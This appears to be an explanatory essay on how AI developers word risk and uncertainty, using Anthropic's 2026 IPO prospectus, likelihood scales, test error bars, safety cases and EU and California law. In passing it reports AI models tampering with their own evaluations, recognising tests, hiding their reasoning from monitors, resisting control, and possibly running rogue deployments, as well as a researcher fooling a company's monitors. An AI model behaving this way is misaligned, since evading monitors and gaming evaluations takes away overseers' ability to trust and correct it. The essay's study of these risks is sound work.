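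The doctrine covers only forecasts, so a company can't safely write "could" about something that has already happened. In *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2021), investors alleged that Google's parent company had reported no material change in its risks after its executives learned of a flaw that exposed users' private data. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, let the main claims proceed, holding that describing a risk as merely hypothetical can mislead investors when the risk has already materialised. It ruled similarly against Facebook in 2023. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question.

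Anthropic reported several events as facts. Besides the intrusions, it told investors that AI systems, including its own, had tried to interfere with the mechanisms used to evaluate them. It also described how a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to try to break into roughly 30 targets and succeeded in a few cases, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The September draft was weaker where it referred to "potential model awareness", since researchers had already found that models sometimes recognise tests. The word "potential" alone wouldn't make the whole prospectus misleading, because courts read such statements in context.

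Safety claims are often opinions, which the law treats differently from statements of fact. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a company that had said in a registration statement that it believed its contracts were legal. The court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement just because it proves wrong, but it can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached the opinion, such as never having consulted a lawyer. By the same reasoning, a company that says "we believe our model is safe" after hardly testing it could mislead investors who would expect thorough tests. The law can therefore require a company to disclose that the evidence behind a claim is weak, which is close to requiring it to state its confidence. California has a separate rule on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

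### Candour or legal protection

Some people see the prospectus as unusually honest. Brian Mulberry, chief market strategist at Zacks Investment Management, praised the American system for making companies explain their risks clearly. The State of AI, an industry site, argued that existential risk had been "unusually cheap" for Anthropic to discuss because it helped the company stand out as the safety-conscious developer. In the prospectus, Anthropic makes the same warnings to potential investors under threat of liability.

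Others see mostly legal convention or salesmanship. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), the columnist Michael Hiltzik called the filing a fair example of its genre and doubted that good intentions stated in an official document would bind anyone. Mowshowitz considered much of it boilerplate. Critics had already accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", meaning that it made its products sound impressive by calling them dangerous, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Before the filing, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* imagined a risk factor in which management considered the collapse of civilisation "an acceptable cost of pursuing its noble mission".

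The two readings are hard to separate because accurate, specific warnings also give a company the most legal protection. A company also risks more in court by omitting a real danger than by including a remote one, so a risk's inclusion on the list is weak evidence of how likely the company thinks it is.

SpaceX also develops AI and faced the same disclosure rule, but wrote less than half as many pages of risk factors as Anthropic. This is some evidence that Anthropic wrote more than its lawyers required. The comparison is imperfect because much of SpaceX's business is rockets and satellites, and it can't show whether Anthropic wrote the additional pages out of candour or as marketing.

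Some of the least dramatic disclosures were more useful to investors. Anthropic said that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Shareholders can therefore expect the company to bear much of the cost of a very large claim. But Wang and Soni found that the draft called the returns on safety spending unclear without disclosing how much Anthropic spent. Investors would want that figure to judge whether the company's safeguards matched its warnings.

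### Whether the warnings affected investors

An investor could believe the warning about extinction and still have no financial reason to avoid the shares. If Anthropic had a 10% chance of going bankrupt, an investor could avoid that loss by putting the money into another company. If the 10% were instead the chance that AI kills everyone, the other investment would become worthless too. Mowshowitz noted that in that case "the stock and the bond perform identically". The cost–loss rule counts only avoidable losses, and selling the shares wouldn't avoid this one.

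Ordinary safety failures, by contrast, can hurt one company without hurting the rest of the market. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that the more immediate question was what "model misbehavior" meant for AI companies' ability to grow. Investors who worried about that could do little except decline to buy shares or demand a lower price. The seven founders jointly control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so public shareholders can't outvote them on safety.

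Investors' estimates of Anthropic's value fell in the weeks before the offering, but they seem to have followed financial news:

| Date | Event | Value or share price |
|---|---|---|
| Early October | Days after news of the draft's warnings | Up to $2 trillion |
| Later in October | Company briefing on its finances | $1.4–1.5 trillion |
| 5 November | 6.4% fall in the Nasdaq 100 index | $1.2–1.3 trillion soon afterwards |
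| 18 November | Anthropic sets the offer price | $83, or about $1.5 trillion |
| 19 November | First day of trading | Opened at $111.50, closed at $97.17 |
| 23 November | Last close before the Axios report | About $87.50 |
| 24 November | Day of the Axios report | Low of about $76 |

The estimates and the first-day prices come from The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Rai's *Anthropic IPO* reports that the company first planned to charge $70 to $78 a share, then raised the price to $83 and sold more shares. Demand was nearly seven times the supply, and the offering raised $81.3 billion, the most on record.

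Strong demand shows that the warnings didn't stop the sale, but it doesn't show that investors ignored them. Investors might have paid $90 without the warnings, or the warnings might have raised the price by making Anthropic seem more trustworthy or its technology more powerful. No otherwise identical company sold shares without the warnings, so there is no comparison price. Anthropic's shares also weren't publicly traded when the warnings first appeared, so nobody could check whether the price fell that day.

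The drop on 24 November is no better as a test, because Axios reported that day that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI considered some unreleased models too dangerous to release. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* relays the main claims, which Axios attributed to more than two dozen sources. They said that some internal models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors, and that the models had been difficult or, at times, impossible to control during tests. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us".

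Anthropic's shares fell below $83 in premarket trading the same day. By then they had lost more than a fifth of their opening price on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* cited worries about high valuations, data-centre costs, insider sales and cheaper rival models. A filing late the previous evening had shown that Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold shares worth more than $280 million. Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut* also mentioned growing scrutiny of AI safety, while Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) said the cause was not immediately clear. Even if the Axios report did push the price down, investors would have been reacting to new claims from staff, not to the month-old prospectus.

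Studies of many companies give better evidence. *IPO first-day returns, offer price revisions, volatility, and form S-1 language* (Loughran and McDonald, 2013) found that companies with more uncertain wording in their first registration statements had larger first-day price rises and more volatile shares afterwards. A large first-day rise means that the company sold its shares for less than the market would soon pay, so hedged language may be associated with a discount for early buyers. The wording need not cause the discount, because companies that are hard to value also have more to hedge.

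Investors seem to learn something from risk factors. Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings*, found that American companies facing more risk disclosed more of it, and that share prices reflected the information. But investors can be slow to notice changes. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020), in *Lazy Prices*, found that share prices barely moved when companies published regular financial reports with wording changed from earlier ones, but that these companies tended to have lower share returns over the following months. Changes to the risk factors were especially informative. Investors in Anthropic may therefore learn more from comparing its first annual report with the prospectus, particularly if the report says that something the prospectus warned could happen has happened.

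## Standards for stating uncertainty

Securities law requires companies to disclose their risks to investors but doesn't specify how to word a probability. Other standards do more to help readers of risk reports, either by defining words such as "unlikely" or by listing what a test report or safety argument should contain. Rules in the European Union and California also cover how AI developers assess and describe catastrophic risk.

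| Standard | What the writer has to state | Who has to follow it | Evidence that it affects decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate panel's scale | A likelihood range, and how good the evidence is | The panel's authors | None known; experiments tested readers' understanding |
| ICD 203 | A likelihood band, confidence and the reasons for doubt | American intelligence analysts | Indirect, from experiments comparing words with numbers |
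| Error bars | How far chance could have shifted a test score | Nobody; it is advice | Indirect, from weather forecasts |
| STREAM | How testers built, ran and interpreted a test | Nobody; it is voluntary | None known |
| Safety case with stated confidence | An argument, the doubts about it and the chance that its conclusion is true | Nobody; it is a proposal | None known |
| EU Code of Practice | Probability, severity and a safety margin | Companies that sign it | None known |
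| California's SB 53 | Nothing materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk | Developers of frontier models | None known |

### Scales for likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the US intelligence agencies each give their writers a fixed list of likelihood terms. The agencies' list is in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203).

| IPCC term | Range | ICD 203 term | Range |
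|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% | – | – |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| More likely than not | Over 50% | – | – |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
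| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% | – | – |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

The two scales define some of the same words differently, so a developer that borrowed either one would have to name it. A 15% chance, for example, is "unlikely" to a climate scientist and "very unlikely" to an intelligence analyst. Both scales, like Kent's, are too coarse for small risks of catastrophe, and ICD 203 has no term for any probability below 1%.

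Both standards treat confidence separately from likelihood. IPCC authors rate confidence on five levels, from "very low" to "very high", based on the amount, quality and consistency of the evidence. ICD 203 tells analysts to base confidence on the quality of their sources and reasoning, and forbids them to state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

The sentence "we have low confidence that an attack is likely" shows the reason for the ban. One reader might conclude that an attack is unlikely and relax. Another might conclude that an attack is likely but the evidence is thin, then look for more evidence and perhaps take precautions in the meantime. AI risk reports add another source of confusion, because "very low" is reassuring when it describes a risk but alarming when it describes confidence in a safety claim.

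In its pilot report on sabotage, Anthropic partly separated the risk rating from statements of confidence. The report gave the rating, and two groups of reviewers wrote separately about how confident they were in the report's conclusions. Both groups had seen evidence that the report left out, so their statements gave readers information they could not have gotten from the report alone.

Under ICD 203, analysts should also explain what causes their uncertainty, which assumptions a judgement depends on and, where appropriate, what developments would change it. AI developers could adopt this rule without agreeing on any numbers, and readers would then know which developments to watch for.

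The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is often compared to the IPCC's work. It describes three outcomes as plausible through 2030: AI progress could slow or level off, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically. It does not assign probabilities to them.

Those outcomes cover almost everything that could happen, so no result in 2030 could show the statement to be wrong. The statement does give governments a reason not to plan for only one of them. But the regional government deciding on a retraining scheme needs to know whether the chance of early arrival is above 5%, and "plausible" could describe 3% or 30%. If the experts disagreed too much to settle on one figure, they could have published the spread of their answers.

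### Reporting a test of dangerous abilities

A test score is an estimate of a model's ability, because other questions of the same kind would have produced a different score. In 2024 Evan Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, recommended that developers report a standard error with every score. For questions marked right or wrong, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. A model that answers 70% of 200 questions correctly has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 6.4 points on either side of 70%.

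This formula assumes that the questions are independent. Suppose the 200 questions form 40 sets of five, and a model always gets either all five questions in a set right or all five wrong. The test then provides only 40 independent results, and the interval extends about 14 points on either side. Miller therefore recommends a calculation that treats related questions as a group.

He also recommends comparing two models question by question. Suppose a new model scores 70% on those 200 questions and its predecessor scored 66%. If the developer treats the scores as separate samples, the 4-point difference has a margin of error of about 9 points and could easily be luck. A question-by-question comparison might show that the new model got 10 questions right that the old one got wrong, and got only 2 wrong that the old one got right. The margin is then about 3.3 points, and the improvement is probably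 real.

Such error bars reflect only the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. Like the intervals around METR's time horizons, they leave out other sources of uncertainty, such as whether the testers drew out the model's full ability or whether the model recognised that it was being tested.

STREAM, a reporting standard that a group of researchers published in 2025, covers more of these doubts. They wrote the first version for tests of chemical and biological abilities. A report that follows it contains:

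- the ability the test measures, the danger it relates to, and any score that would rule the danger in or out
- the number and type of questions, an example, and how the graders marked the answers
- the version of the model, the safeguards that were active, and how testers tried to draw out its ability
- the average score, the uncertainty around it and the number of runs
- how people performed on the same test and who they were, or why there is no human comparison
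- the developer's conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed

The last item would have filled a gap in several developers' reports from 2025. The GPT-5.3-Codex card would not meet the first item, because it gave no pass marks for its cybersecurity tests. But STREAM is a standard for reporting tests, so a developer could follow it closely even if the test itself was poor.

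### How sure can a safety case be?

Even a complete test report doesn't show how strongly the results support releasing a model. A safety case is meant to show this by arguing from evidence to a claim such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines how a decision-maker could judge the chance that such a claim is true.

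Confidence in a safety claim is like confidence in a weather forecast. Suppose a forecaster says that tomorrow will be sunny, and past records show that such forecasts are right 95% of the time. The 95% describes the reliability of the forecasting, not tomorrow's weather. Similarly, a developer might say with 90% confidence that an AI system has less than a 1% chance of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The 1% describes the system, and the 90% is a judgement about the argument for the claim. A developer may be able to support a modest claim with high confidence, but a claim of no risk only with low confidence.

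Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0, a method developed by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. The developer first builds an argument in which each step follows logically from the evidence and stated assumptions. Then the developer and outside critics search for reasons to doubt it, called defeaters. Finally, decision-makers judge whether they can accept the remaining doubts. The method assigns probabilities only to arguments that have passed the logical check.

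To show how the probabilities combine, they took a claim that the developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the system offline within seven days. It depends on three smaller claims, each with its own evidence and an assumption about that evidence. All the numbers are hypothetical:

| Smaller claim | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the assumption | Product |
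|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new type of attack within 1 day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| The developer updates the safety case within 5 days | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| The developer takes the system offline within 1 day | 80% | 70% | 56% |

There is also an 80% chance that the three steps follow one another without delay. Multiplying 48%, 81%, 56% and 80% gives about 17% confidence in the seven-day claim. A more cautious method adds up the four doubts, which total more than 100%, so it gives no assurance at all.

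To reach 95% confidence in the seven-day claim, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components. A complete safety case would have many more components. Barrett and colleagues think even 95% confidence might not be enough for a high-risk system.

Multiplying the components' confidence levels understates overall confidence if the components tend to hold or fail together. Seven independent components at 95% each give 70% overall, but if they always held or failed together, they would give 95%. Every component of the seven-day case has to hold, so separate weaknesses give the argument more ways to fail. By contrast, a shared weakness would make Anthropic's four arguments against severe misalignment less convincing.

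The calculation can also give more thorough work a lower score. When a developer writes down a hidden assumption, it counts as another component and lowers the stated confidence, even though the argument is now easier to check. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to adjust for this by hand, but the result then depends partly on who makes the adjustment.

Reviewers' high confidence in a claim may have little to do with the evidence in the safety case. If they were 94% sure before reading the case and 95% sure afterwards, it added almost nothing to their confidence. Assurance 2.0 therefore compares confidence before and after. METR's agreement that the risk from automated research was "very low" in February 2026 shows why this comparison is useful, because METR relied largely on evidence from outside Anthropic's report.

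### Where the numbers come from

The calculation needs probabilities for its smallest claims, and some of these are forecasts, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable system. Barrett and colleagues tried getting these probabilities from 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which they told to act as experts such as economists and policy analysts. Each copy gave a probability, saw a summary of the others' answers and could revise its own, for up to five rounds.

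On 100 Metaculus questions whose answers were already known, the artificial panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters. It also gave less extreme probabilities. Good calibration alone doesn't show that the panel gave higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that didn't.

The panel estimated a 67% chance that developers would have incentives not to shut a system down. Its average estimates for such doubts changed by only a few points when the researchers repeated the exercise. But copies of one model probably share the same mistakes, so their agreement shows that the method is repeatable but doesn't show that the 67% estimate is right.

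Barrett and colleagues also propose a score for deciding which doubts to investigate first. It adds the chance that a doubt is justified to the confidence gained by refuting it, then divides by the effort of investigating. A doubt about undetected attacks scores (0.75 + 0.08)/0.6, or 1.38, and a doubt about the shutdown procedure scores (0.65 + 0.03)/0.8, or 0.85. Adding the first two numbers is questionable because a doubt that is very likely justified would score highly even if resolving it made no difference to the conclusion. Multiplying them would give that doubt a score of zero and would still rank undetected attacks first in this example.

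Many people who work with safety cases distrust such calculations. The paper cites interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had negative views of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view. An earlier review found that supporters usually illustrated their methods with examples instead of testing them in controlled experiments or against past cases. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves say that the overall percentage means little in absolute terms, and recommend using it to compare arguments or find the weakest part of one.

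AI developers have no agreed level of confidence to aim for. Standards for car electronics and aircraft software specify how much assurance each level of risk requires. Ziosi and colleagues point out that existing standards for AI risk mostly address systems built for narrow purposes. Developers of frontier models therefore decide for themselves how much assurance is enough.

### Objections from safety engineering

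In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object mainly that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and AI researchers cite their use in such industries as a reason to adopt them.

In other industries, engineers start the safety case when they start designing the system, and keep revising it until they retire the system. AI researchers mostly ask whether a finished model is safe to deploy. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not just because it didn't crash in tests. The objection is especially important for frontier AI because Anthropic judged that its own use of its models was more likely to cause catastrophic harm than its customers' use. A safety case written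 for public release could be finished after much of that internal use had already happened.

They also criticise the cyber safety case that Barrett and colleagues started from. The original version gave evidence for the claim that a system "poses no risk" of new kinds of attack, but did not explain why the evidence was sufficient. Barrett and colleagues supplied some of the missing steps, and their low confidence figures suggest how much the original had omitted.

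Extinction causes a further problem. If risk is probability multiplied by severity, and the severity is effectively infinite, even a negligible probability produces an infinite risk. Feakins and colleagues suggest the British principle of reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". A developer can then stop adding safeguards only when the cost of another would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. This is stricter than the cost–loss rule because the developer has to pay for some safeguards that cost more than they are expected to save. But the developer still needs a rough estimate of the benefit to judge what is disproportionate.

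Under the approach of Feakins and colleagues, a developer would record each hazard, what it did in response and who accepted the remaining risk. For example, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported a training method that cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Under this approach, a named person would then have to accept the remaining risk or fund more work, which would make it easier to see who had acted on a caveat. Feakins and colleagues illustrate the approach with a case assembled from published research, so it is unclear whether using it would change a developer's decisions.

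### What the law requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks developers of the most capable models to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm to the public. Estimates can be numbers or qualitative scores, so a rating such as "low" could be enough. Developers also have to define which risks they will accept, with a safety margin that allows for weak tests, failing safeguards and later improvements in the model's abilities. The Code lists the past accuracy of similar assessments as one example of what to consider when setting the margin, which gives developers a reason to keep a record of their calibration.

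METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might turn these requirements into a policy. A model reaches one of its cybersecurity thresholds when it has a 50% chance of solving challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The framework also bases safety margins on the level of uncertainty and includes estimates of when the developer may reach higher levels of risk.

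Suppose a developer estimates that its model can solve six-hour challenges half the time, with an interval of three to twelve hours. The central estimate is below METR's threshold, but the model would be above the threshold with a margin based on the top of the interval. The developer would then have to protect the model against most thieves and check the identity of anyone who wanted to use its advanced cyber abilities. METR cautions that its example may not fully comply with the Code and that the safeguards may be insufficient.

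The Code is voluntary, but it helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can't fine a company just for departing from the Code, but a company that hasn't signed has to show in some other way that it assesses and reduces systemic risks.

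California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. The ban doesn't cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can sue. The penalty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and is at most $1 million per violation.

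As in securities law, a sincere belief might not protect a developer that had hardly tested its model. A developer that published "very low" while its own staff put the risk at 5% would be in a weaker position, though it could argue that "very low" has no fixed meaning, a defence it would lose if it had published "below 0.1%". The law may therefore give cautious lawyers a reason to prefer words to numbers. But a range with an honest account of its basis would also help a developer show that its claim was reasonable, even if it later proved wrong.

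California can now penalise a misleading safety claim, and the EU can penalise a failure to assess and reduce systemic risk. Neither requires a developer to publish the probability of a catastrophe.

### The dispute over numerical estimates

Some researchers want developers to do more than the law requires. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that methods for assessing AI risk remain underdeveloped, and that managing the risk well requires systematic models of the possible harm. They propose building scenarios of how harm could occur and attaching quantitative estimates to them.

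A similar dispute arose over the American Reactor Safety Study, which estimated the probability of severe nuclear accidents in 1975. Reviewers concluded that it had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped treating its overall risk figure as reliable. But the study had stated its assumptions, so critics could challenge them individually and later analysts could improve on them.

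Critics of numerical estimates can point out that errors multiply. Suppose a scenario has three steps, and analysts could be wrong about the probability of each by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent, the combined estimate could be wrong by a factor of about seven. An estimate of 0.01% would then have a range of roughly 0.0015% to 0.07%. That range is enough to settle a decision with a threshold of 0.1%, which lies above it, but not one with a threshold of 0.02%, which lies inside it. The estimate is therefore useful only if the developer also publishes the range.

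METR stated uncertainty mostly in words in its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, which studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies' internal agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" for a small rogue deployment, in which AI agents keep working without anyone at the company knowing or agreeing. The agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down.

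This wording is arguably vague. "Plausibly" could mean 10% or 60%, and an agent's ability and motive to do something don't show how likely it is to do it. METR also expected more robust rogue deployments to become "substantially more plausible in the coming months". Nobody can score that forecast, because it gives neither a starting probability nor a later one.

In the report's defence, METR had no record of past rogue deployments from which to calculate a rate. One of its researchers worked inside Anthropic for weeks, acting in place of an AI model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempts almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes. One person's experience can reveal a weakness, but it can't show how often a model would exploit it. The report was also specific enough for companies to act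 on, since it identified investigation and shutdown as the defences that would work.

METR says its access allowed it to limit the risk "without the caveats needed by previous projects". Better access justifies more confidence, but some doubt must remain. The conclusion that agents "did not have the ability" to hide a large rogue deployment would be more informative if METR had said whether it was 90% or 99% sure.

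### One safety claim, rewritten

In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that there was a "very low" catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR (2026) published two versions of its review of that claim, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines of the second. The example below shows how Anthropic's claim might read if it met the standards for wording, testing and safety margins. All the numbers, dates, tests and commitments in it are invented.

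> We estimate a 0.03% chance that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model of ours, will contribute to a catastrophe (at least 1,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage) by automating research and development between 1 March and 31 August 2026. We call this risk "very low", which in this report means 0.01% to 0.1%. Our main argument implies a risk of 0.01%, but we raised the estimate because we see a 2% chance that the argument contains a serious error, in which case the risk would be about 1%. Our five assessors' own estimates ranged from 0.003% to 0.3%. We have low confidence in the 0.03% estimate because it relies on a small staff survey and a single set of 50 research tasks. Opus 4.6 completed 12 of the tasks without help (24%, with a 95% interval of 12% to 36%). We would reassess the risk immediately if a model completed more than half, which we think has a 10% chance of happening by 31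 August. In January we set a limit of 0.1% for this risk. One assessor's estimate is above the limit, so we will monitor all our research agents and require a person to approve every large training run until all five estimates are below it.

The confidence level has its own sentence, as ICD 203 requires, and the test result has an error bar. The claim identifies a result that would change the conclusion, as STREAM recommends. The last paragraph applies a safety margin of the kind the EU Code calls for. A reader who saw only a risk of 0.03% against a limit of 0.1% would conclude that the company had no reason to act, but with the assessors' range, the company's own rule requires extra monitoring.

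The 10% forecast about research tasks also gives readers something they can check within six months, which the 0.03% estimate does not.
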